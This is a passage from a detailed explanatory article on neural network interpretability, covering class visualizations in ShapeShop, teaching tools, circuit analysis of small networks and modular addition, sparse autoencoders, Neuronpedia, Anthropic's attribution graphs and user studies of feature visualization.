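In the picture for one of $K$ classes, each other class leaves an imprint of strength $-1/(K-1)$ relative to the class's own image. With only the two lines, the strength is −1, so the picture for the vertical line shows a bright vertical line and an equally strong dark horizontal one, which cancel where they cross. The imprint weakens to −1/3 with four classes and −1/5 with six.

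The score rises too. If the images all have the same contrast and are uncorrelated with one another, the correlation between a class's picture and its own image is $\sqrt{(K-1)/K}$.

| Classes | Imprint of another class | Score in the simple classifier | ShapeShop's scores for the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.71 | not given |
| 4 | −1/3 | 0.87 | 0.52 and 0.53 |
| 6 | −1/5 | 0.91 | 0.59 and 0.57 |

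In this classifier, the dark band fades and the score improves although the network has learned nothing more about lines. With two classes, the score is no use even for distinguishing the lines. The vertical line's picture matches the horizontal line as well as it matches the vertical one, because taking the absolute value removes the difference between bright and dark.

This illustration doesn't prove anything about ShapeShop's networks, which have hidden layers, start from random weights and train for many steps. The simple classifier predicts the direction of the change but not its size, since ShapeShop's scores are much lower. ShapeShop's shapes also overlap, which the score calculation ignores.

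Part of the argument does apply to ShapeShop's networks, because their outputs always add up to 1. A change to the image that raises one output must lower the others by the same total amount, so at any starting image the gradients for all the classes add up to zero at every pixel. With two classes, the first step towards "vertical" is the opposite of the first step towards "horizontal". Wherever one picture starts to get brighter, the other gets darker, and this would happen even in an untrained network with random weights. With more classes, the darkening is spread over more pictures. Later steps can break this symmetry, because the two images are no longer the same.

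Some programs avoid the problem by removing softmax before they calculate the gradient, so that they change the image only to raise the class's own value. Keras' *Grad-CAM class activation visualization*, a tutorial on a related method, does this. ShapeShop keeps softmax, so it can also raise the class's probability by lowering the other classes' values.

The square's corners have a similar explanation. Subtracting the mean of the images removes much of what the square and circle share, which leaves the corners. This doesn't explain why the convolutional network showed them more clearly than the perceptron did, but with one run of each, the difference could come from the random starting weights. So could the rise from 0.52 and 0.53 to 0.59 and 0.57.

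To separate the two explanations, someone could keep four classes but make the two extra ones circles, squares, or two fixed random patterns about as bright as the circles and overlapping the lines by about as much. If the number of classes is what matters, the bands should fade by a similar amount each time. If the network is learning what a line is from seeing curves, circles should help much more than random patterns. Each version would need a few dozen runs with different starting weights, which is feasible because ShapeShop trains in close to real time. The code is public, although Hohman and colleagues ask users to install specific software versions from that period.

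Another test would measure the networks' behaviour instead of relying on the pictures. If the six-class network has learned a better representation of a line, it should tell vertical from horizontal more reliably than the two-class network when the lines are thicker, broken or slightly tilted. For a fair comparison, the test should use only which of the two line outputs is larger, since the six-class network has more ways to be wrong.

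The two-line experiment shows that a classifier only has to learn what separates its classes. Nothing in the training data required the network to learn that a line is straight. This makes ShapeShop a good demonstration for students, even if its scores don't measure what they seem to.

### Small networks in the classroom

TensorFlow Playground, which trains networks on points in a square, is the best-known teaching tool of this kind. Smilkov and colleagues chose its settings based on their experience teaching software engineers. For example, a network without hidden layers can separate two groups of points only with a straight line, but students can add the square of a coordinate as an extra input and watch the same network draw a curved boundary. If they set the learning rate (the size of the training steps) to its maximum, they can see training fail completely. They can also sometimes see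 that units in an early layer have already solved the problem and that many of the other units have little effect on the result.

The Playground's web address changes to record the current settings, so a teacher can prepare a network and share it as a link. Teachers can also hide controls that a lesson doesn't need. According to *GAN Lab*, Google built the Playground into its internal machine learning course, which it later opened to the public. *Quantum Machine Learning Playground* (2025) bases the design of a new teaching tool on the Playground.

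GAN Lab applies the approach to a harder subject, a pair of networks trained against each other. One learns to produce fake data, and the other learns to tell it from real data. CNN Explainer, from 2020, lets learners click through a small convolutional network that classifies photographs, from an overview of all the layers down to the arithmetic of a single window. Transformer Explainer, from 2024, runs GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, inside the browser. Learners type a sentence and watch the model calculate which word might come next. GPT-2 is much larger than the other networks here, and learners explore an already trained model instead of training their own.

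The evidence that people learn from these tools is thin. Smilkov and colleagues report that the Playground engaged students, and that people on Reddit competed to classify its spiral data. They cite good evidence that animation helps learners when it is used in simulations, but they did not test what the Playground's users had learned. Visitor numbers, like those for GAN Lab's demo, measure interest rather than learning. A direct test would be to have students predict what happens when they double the learning rate or remove a layer, and compare those who had used the tool with those who had spent the same time reading.

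Professionals use small models too. For *Ablate, Variate, and Contemplate* (2019), Cashman, Perer and colleagues interviewed four people who build neural networks, one of whom preferred to start with a small model because it trains faster and seems more stable. Their tool, REMAP, lets users browse a collection of small trained networks, remove or replace a layer, and train the new version. The paper also quotes a 1989 warning that "even small networks can behave in ways that defy comprehension".

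### Many explanations of one tiny network

In a tiny network, researchers can check every possible explanation of a given type instead of stopping at the first one that fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this for networks that compute simple logical functions. One was exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

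Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then searched it in two ways. In the first, they tested every sub-network, or circuit, and found 85 that still gave the right answer when they removed the rest of the network. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to read its units as logic gates that fitted the activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

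In the second, Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm and looked for units that could be carrying out its steps. They tested each group of units by intervention, swapping in its values from a different input, and counted it as a match only if the network's output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, but both matched, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

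As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first method and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. The first method's count is an underestimate because it excludes the largest circuits. None of the trained networks had exactly one explanation under the first method, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Choosing the simplest circuit did not identify a single explanation either.

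An explanation that passes the swapping test correctly predicts the network's behaviour under intervention, but an explanation that names a different algorithm can pass too. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if the goal is to predict or control the network. An engineer with that goal can treat a unit as an AND gate to predict what happens when the unit is changed, but passing the test doesn't justify claiming that the unit is the AND gate.

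Networks trained on more tasks may have fewer competing explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of the same size to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, although it levelled off after four functions. They also tested a somewhat larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that language models are very different from their networks, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem of competing explanations goes away at larger scales needs to show why.

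### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock (10 + 3 = 1), has become a standard test case. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, performs this addition. Transformers use attention to combine information from different parts of the input. The network seemed to place each number at an angle on a circle and add the angles, so researchers named the method the Clock.

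Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add numbers that wrap around at 59. They argued that some of these networks used a different method. Each number $a$ sits on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a whole multiple of $2\pi/59$. In the Clock, the network's value for a candidate answer $c$ is

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. This requires multiplying the two inputs, which attention can do. In the method that they call the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the answer depends on which slice the midpoint falls in:

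$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Because of the extra factor, a Pizza network should struggle with numbers that are far apart on the circle. When two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, which belongs to every slice. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on a network whose attention they had fixed, so that the network could not use attention to multiply. When they stripped it down to one of its circles, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its outputs, and the Clock formula for 75%. The network then got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero for certain distances between the two numbers. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, because each circle compensated for the others at some of the distances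 where they did poorly. A network with normal attention had no such weak distances, and got every sum right with three circles.

They then gradually varied the strength of attention and found a sharp switch between the two methods, at a point that depended on the network's width. All the networks they compared had the same data and answered every test sum correctly. Many used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers.

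Two later papers dispute that these are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one more general method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In their account, each group of units narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer is in all the sets. They liken the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that implement the same search procedure with different data structures.

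In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues analysed hundreds of new networks, as well as the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Looking at whole groups of units together, they found that the supposed Clock network arranged its inputs in almost the same disc as the Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

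This disagreement is partly about how much detail an algorithm's description should include, but it is also about facts, since researchers reached opposite conclusions about what one published network computes. The network's task fits in a 59-by-59 table and anyone can inspect all of its numbers, yet this challenge took more than two years to appear. A user who spends 40 minutes exploring a production model should expect to get some things wrong.

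### When small-model findings carry over

Researchers still use small networks because they can control everything about them. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) adapts the modular addition network to study how a skill learned in one language transfers to another, and argues that this analysis would be impossible with real language data and full-size models. The value of this work depends on whether the findings hold in larger networks.

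Induction heads are the best-known case of a finding in small models that also held in large ones. An attention head is one of the many parallel units in a transformer's attention mechanism. An induction head looks back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it will come next. Given "A B C D A B C", it predicts "D". Researchers at Anthropic first described these heads in transformers with only two layers, and in 2022 they reported finding them in much larger models. They also proposed that the heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its input. The evidence for that claim was causal in the smallest models but mostly correlational in the large ones.

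Research on this kind of copying also shows that differences in circuit structure may not carry over to differences in function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automatic method to find the circuit for this copying task in five language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They varied how common the words in the input were and ran the search three times for each condition, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits looked different, and those for rare words were consistently larger. But when they tested each circuit on the other conditions, they found no reliable evidence that the models handle rare words differently. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most conditions shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

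To check that their tests could detect a real difference, researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different parts of the network. The tests found the difference. Small models are useful for this because researchers can build one with a known answer and check whether a tool finds it.

The circles that small networks use for modular addition have carried over in part to larger models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's language model with 8 billion parameters, which also uses circles to add. To answer "What month is six months after August?", Llama uses its ordinary circuitry for adding base-10 numbers, whose circles have periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, even though language models represent months on a circle with 12 positions. Someone who had studied only the small networks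 might have expected Llama to use the 12-position circle for the addition too.

Méloux and colleagues' finding that explanations are not unique also holds in a language model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports 20 sub-networks of the model that all perform the same task well. As the search found more of them, they had fewer parts common to all.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied the exhaustive approach to language models, a few neurons at a time. He asked three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. He also asked the first step alone, whose answer is "France". When he copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from the one-step question into the two-step question, the model usually gave the answer to the first step. Copying the activations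 of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

A demonstration like this doesn't prove that the 12 neurons are the mechanism, so Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of them. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and sometimes just one was. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened more often when the model was less sure of its original answer, though he found that pattern only after looking at the data.

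Language models also lack an obvious unit of explanation, while XOR networks are small enough to treat each neuron separately. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits in five language models at two levels of detail. Circuits made of large components, such as whole blocks of neurons, were consistent across examples of a task, but circuits for different tasks consisted of largely the same blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task but changed from example to example. Neither kind of circuit gives a researcher a single part of the network that corresponds to a single class, which ShapeShop gives its users by default.

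## How do newer tools look inside language models?

ActiVis shows how strongly neurons respond to a group of inputs, but not which neurons in one layer drive those in the next. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) is a browser tool that draws these links for InceptionV1, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. It summarizes the classifier's responses to all 1.2 million images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

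For each image, the program finds every channel's highest activation in the image and records the top channels in each layer. It then counts how many images of each class have a given channel on that list. To link neighbouring layers, it calculates how much each channel in one layer contributes to each channel in the next, records the largest contributors for every image, and counts again. A graph algorithm then picks out the channels and links that matter most for one class. The user chooses a class and sees these channels as a diagram, with feature visualizations and example images to help interpret them.

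Counting gives every image the same weight, so a few extreme activations can't make a channel look typical of a class, as they can with the averages in ActiVis. But a count doesn't show how strong the activations were.

InceptionV1 accurately classifies photographs of tench, a yellow-brown fish. The model's diagram for this class includes a channel that Hohman and colleagues label "hands holding fish", which receives strong input from channels for scales, people and fish. The channel probably appears because anglers photograph their catch. The diagram is good evidence that this channel is often among the most active for tench, but it can't show whether the classifier needs the hands. Researchers could test this by switching the channel off and counting how many tench the classifier still recognised.

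### Why neurons were not enough

Summit's diagrams make sense only if a person can give each channel a name. In language models, people often can't name the neurons, because a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe this as a major obstacle to understanding the models. They give the usual explanation, called superposition, that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

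Suppose a layer has two units, whose values can be negative, and the model has to keep track of three concepts that rarely occur together. It can give each concept a direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The next layer checks for a concept by multiplying each unit's value by the matching number in that concept's direction and adding the results. When only A is present, the result is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. Replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only A, and the same check works for B and C. The model can therefore store three concepts in two units, but neither unit corresponds to a single concept. The first unit, for example, is positive for A and negative for both B and C. If an ActiVis user averaged the activations over equal numbers of instances of A, B and C, the average for both units would be zero.

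A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover directions like these. It takes a layer's activations, turns them into a much longer list of numbers, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the first step as

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

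where $x$ holds the layer's activations, $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of weights, the two $b$ terms are constants, and $g$ is traditionally the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in $f$ is the activation of one learned feature. To rebuild $x$, the autoencoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training reduces the rebuilding error and also penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. In the example above, an autoencoder with three features could learn A, B and C.

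In October 2023, Anthropic's researchers reported on their Transformer Circuits Thread that a sparse autoencoder had extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. These features describe what a layer contains, but it is hard to trace how one affects another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a learned feature usually combines extremely many neurons, each with its own non-linear function. They propose transcoders, which learn to predict a block of neurons' output from its input using a small number of active features. Researchers can then replace the block with a transcoder and use simple multiplications to trace how one feature affects another.

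### A feature page

Neuronpedia is an open-source website where anyone can browse learned features. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it, and its funders include Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. According to Neuronpedia, users can search more than 50 million features and other directions by label, or enter a sentence to find the features that respond to it most.

Each feature has a page showing the passages of text that activate it most, the words it makes more likely to come next, and how often it is active. Users can enter their own text to see where the feature activates. They can also steer the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text, and compare the result with the ordinary output.

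Feature 10965 in layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B has the label "numeric values related to measurements". According to Neuronpedia, OpenAI's model GPT-4o mini wrote this label, and nobody has scored it. The page draws its examples from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 3 million tokens in total. The label is a hypothesis, which a user can start to test in seconds by entering "three kilometres" and "three sisters" and comparing the results. Other features have no label, such as one in Google's Gemma 3 4B, whose page displays "No Explanations Found" and a button to generate one with a Claude model.

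Automatic labels depend partly on arbitrary choices. In a post for the site's users, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Lin and Chanin say that the wording of the prompt and the data given to the labelling model are often "vibes-based". They add that scoring a label costs even more than writing it, which may be why some labels have no score.

### From a prompt to an attribution graph

Circuit tracing connects learned features into a diagram of how a model reached one output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first worked out that the state was Texas or had memorised a link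 between Dallas and Austin.

They began by replacing the model's neurons with 30 million learned features. These came from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's block of neurons and all later ones:

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the neurons in layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds the directions those features write. On average, about 235 features are active for each token.

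A model with these replacement parts doesn't always behave like the original. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the replacement probably matches more often on ordinary text. For each prompt they study, they add error terms that correct the whole difference and keep the original model's attention fixed. These changes guarantee that the output matches exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the replacement works in the same way as the original.

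The program then calculates how much each feature contributes to every later one. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is its activation times the weight that connects them, and the contributions add up to the total input of $t$:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, while another feature has activation 3 and a weight of −0.2 to it. They contribute 2 and −0.6, for a total of 1.4, which activates the "say Austin" feature if it needs at least 1. According to the diagram, removing the "Texas" feature would lower the total to −0.6 and make the "say Austin" feature inactive.

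Even a short prompt can produce millions of these links, so the program removes the less important ones. It first turns each feature's inputs into shares that add up to 1, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. It then adds up a feature's influence on the output over every possible path. If $P$ is the table of shares, the total influence is

$$P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For example, if "Texas" supplies 20% of the output's input directly, and also 60% of the input to a feature that supplies another 50%, its total influence is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

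The user chooses how much of the diagram to remove. Ameisen and colleagues compared four settings on a prompt in which the model must complete an acronym. The completeness score estimates how much of the input to the important nodes the remaining diagram explains.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
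| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers next read the example texts for the remaining features and sorted them by hand into groups with names such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". They had tried to automate this, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. In the simplified diagram for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". The diagram also has a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both reasoning and a shortcut.

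### Checking the graph by intervention

The diagram describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram on the original model. They had settled on the feature names and groups before they saw the results. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

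They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified a group of "California" features. In the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, because the swap should not have produced California's capital if the model used only a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. When they swapped in places that weren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

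Some of the agreement between diagram and experiment is automatic. The method holds the suppressed features at their new values up to a chosen layer, so any effects on other features before that layer must match the diagram. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. They suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value. These features are never negative in normal use, so the experiment shows that they can change the answer but may exaggerate how much they usually do.

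An arithmetic example shows how easily a plausible explanation can be wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features tracks the last digits and others track the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the tens digit but gave the last digit of 9 + 9, as though it had added the remaining digit to itself. By that rule, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiments still supported the broader claim that the model uses separate pathways for the last digit and the approximate size, since suppressing the first left the second mostly intact.

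### What has changed since ActiVis

ActiVis users had to leave the tool to test an idea about a neuron, usually by training another model. Users of a circuit tracer can suppress a group of features and see within the same session whether the answer changes. The tracer's diagram also shows how active each feature is and how much it contributes to the answer.

But a person or an AI still has to name the nodes, and the names can be wrong even where checking is easy. Arithmetic is easier to check than most concepts because a feature can be tested on every case in a range. Ameisen and colleagues plotted features' responses to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the plots exposed numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on example texts alone. For instance, they had labeled a feature for "6 plus 9" as one for any sum ending in 5.

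*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written descriptions of signals, the pieces of information that cause an attention head to look at a particular word. One AI model described each signal, and another judged whether the description matched the contexts where the signal was strongest better than it matched random contexts. The descriptions did better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2, 50% in a small model called Pythia and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three.

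Natural language autoencoders, a newer method, produce whole paragraphs instead of labels. One model translates activations into text, and a second translates the text back into activations as a check. Neuronpedia began hosting these autoencoders in May 2026. Lin and Chanin warn users that the translations can be made up.

### Limits of circuit tracing

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found features for a planned rhyme in only about half the poems they investigated. Their published cases are all successes, and they say the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing even in those cases.

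The learned features don't fully reproduce the model's activations. The normalised error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 11.5% for the 18-layer model. These figures measure the gap between real and rebuilt activations, not the share of the model's behaviour that remains unexplained. On unusual prompts, the gap can include everything researchers want to explain. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware written in scrambled letters, it refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal.

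The graphs also don't explain attention. Predicting "Sally" after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" takes the kind of copying that induction heads do. The graph links the first "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Similarly, when the model correctly answered "B" (1945) to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)" and left out the step of recognising the right date.

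A graph also leaves out inactive features, although some answers depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress. To find them, researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

Learned features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Grouping features by hand works around the problem for one prompt but makes it harder to tell whether another prompt uses the same mechanism.

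The graphs are also better at predicting nearby effects than distant ones. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But when the researchers changed a feature in both the original model and its replacement, the results differed more with each layer.

A simpler graph is not always more accurate. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer, which is easier to read but would hide any real back-and-forth between Copenhagen and Denmark features.

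### Which tools people can use now

Anthropic's researchers use the interactive graph viewer in their own work and published it along with their findings. It lets them click from node to node, read each feature's example texts and group nodes. Lindsey and colleagues say it takes some time to learn. Outsiders can explore the published graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku but can't make new ones, because Anthropic keeps the model's weights private.

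Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for models with public weights. It computes graphs, displays them and runs interventions. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Neuronpedia hosts a viewer for the graphs on its website. At first, users could trace only Google's Gemma 2 2B there. In August 2025, Neuronpedia added Qwen3 4B and limited prompts to 64 tokens. By January 2026, according to Neuronpedia, the library could handle any model in the widely used Transformers format for which someone had trained transcoders.

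Researchers have also started to fill the gap around attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes graphs for Qwen3 1.7B that use a method from OpenMOSS, a Chinese research group. Triangular nodes stand for attention, and clicking on one shows which pairs of features caused the model to attend from one word to another. The post also introduces a viewer for a small OpenAI model trained to have few connections, with a note that the work "has not yet been fully validated".

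Neuronpedia is still active. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, published a post on 15 October 2026, and the site covers models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) presents the software that now runs Neuronpedia's tracing and steering. While checking it against other programs, Lin's team found and helped fix several whose incorrect outputs could mislead users before they interpret anything.

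Google's Language Interpretability Tool, released as open source in 2020, is closer to ActiVis. Users can browse instances and subsets, see which words contributed most to an output, and compare two models side by side. They can also edit a sentence and rerun the model, which changes the input but not the model's internals. Meta's LLM Transparency Tool, described earlier, traces predictions through the model's own neurons and needs no second network.

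### Do circuits hold beyond one prompt?

An attribution graph describes one prompt, so a researcher studying how a model handles a whole task has to check whether the same parts appear across prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared large-component circuits with single-neuron circuits on six tasks, using 1,000 examples of each task. Parts that appeared in at least half of the examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's large-component circuit and 3.9% of its neuron circuit.

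Removing a task's own circuit of large components reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuit found also depended heavily on the scoring method. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits with an overlap of 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical, while one of these methods produced circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. Preliminary tests suggest that circuits made of learned features are not both consistent and specific either.

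A circuit can also reproduce a model's behaviour without being a single mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two tasks that Llama 3.1 8B handles differently, addition and remembering which object is in which box. They scored circuits so that 1 means matching the full model and 0 means doing no better than with the whole circuit disabled. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. A circuit from the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, so a high score did not show that it combined two mechanisms.

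A circuit found on one version of a task may not work on another. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of a task and compared 136 pairs of the resulting circuits. In only 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other's version. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that position but only 0.27 on the eighth.

Franco and colleagues found similar differences in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary". GPT-2's circuits depended heavily on the order of the names, while Pythia's were more sensitive to small changes in wording. Someone who explores one example and assumes the model always works that way can therefore be wrong, even if the graph is accurate.

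### Back to neurons, or on to weights

Arora and colleagues question whether learned features are necessary. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on choosing the right verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb can depend on a noun some distance away. To test a set of neurons, they replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. About 200 neurons were enough for a near-perfect score, roughly the same as the number of features the best sparse autoencoders needed.

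The improvement came from two changes. The researchers used the neurons' activations before the block mixes them into its output, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a more accurate way to estimate each neuron's contribution. They then repeated the Dallas example on Llama and found small sets of neurons for steps such as identifying a city's state. Changing these neurons changed the model's answer.

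Using neurons avoids the error terms because nothing has to imitate the model, but it doesn't make the neurons easy to name. The verb test used only four sentence patterns, so the same 200 neurons may not work for other kinds of sentence.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up the model's weights instead of its activations. They argue that transcoders describe a different kind of function from the one the network computes, which makes it hard to predict what happens when someone edits the network or gives it unfamiliar text. Their method divides each table of weights into many simple pieces and trains them so that only a few matter for any input. During training, it searches for the combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal would do the most damage, and adjusts the pieces until the model can do without them.

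Bushnaq and colleagues built attribution graphs from these pieces and used what they learned to rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions. The edit had the effect they expected. This is a harder test than suppressing a feature, because it requires correctly predicting the effect of a permanent change. But their model has only 67 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.3 70B.

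## Do the pictures and examples show what a unit responds to?

Most of these tools explain a unit by showing either a feature visualization, which is a picture produced by activation maximization, or the dataset examples that activate the unit most. If these displays convey what a unit responds to, someone who has studied them should be able to predict the unit's response to an input they haven't seen. Since 2020, researchers have tested whether people can do this.

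### A two-choice test

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes the first experiment of this kind on units inside a network. The network was InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), the classifier that Summit displays. In each round, a participant saw reference images for one channel, nine that activate it very strongly and nine very weakly, along with two new photographs, one from each extreme. The participant had to pick the new photograph that activates the channel strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

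In some rounds the reference images were feature visualizations made with the 2017 method of Chris Olah and colleagues, and in others they were photographs from ImageNet. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% without any reference images. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that participants did better with them. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

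Only ten people took part in this experiment, but a second one with 23 people gave similar scores of 91% for photographs and 72% for feature visualizations. When participants saw one reference image instead of 18, the scores were 73% and 65%.

The second experiment also compared people who knew about these networks with people who didn't, and found no significant difference. The researchers had suspected that articles about feature visualization show unusually clear units. Participants did slightly better on units that Olah and colleagues had picked out as easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

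One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people usually want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs. That is a good reply for someone like an engineer at Facebook, whose model will only process real data.

### Which part of the image matters?

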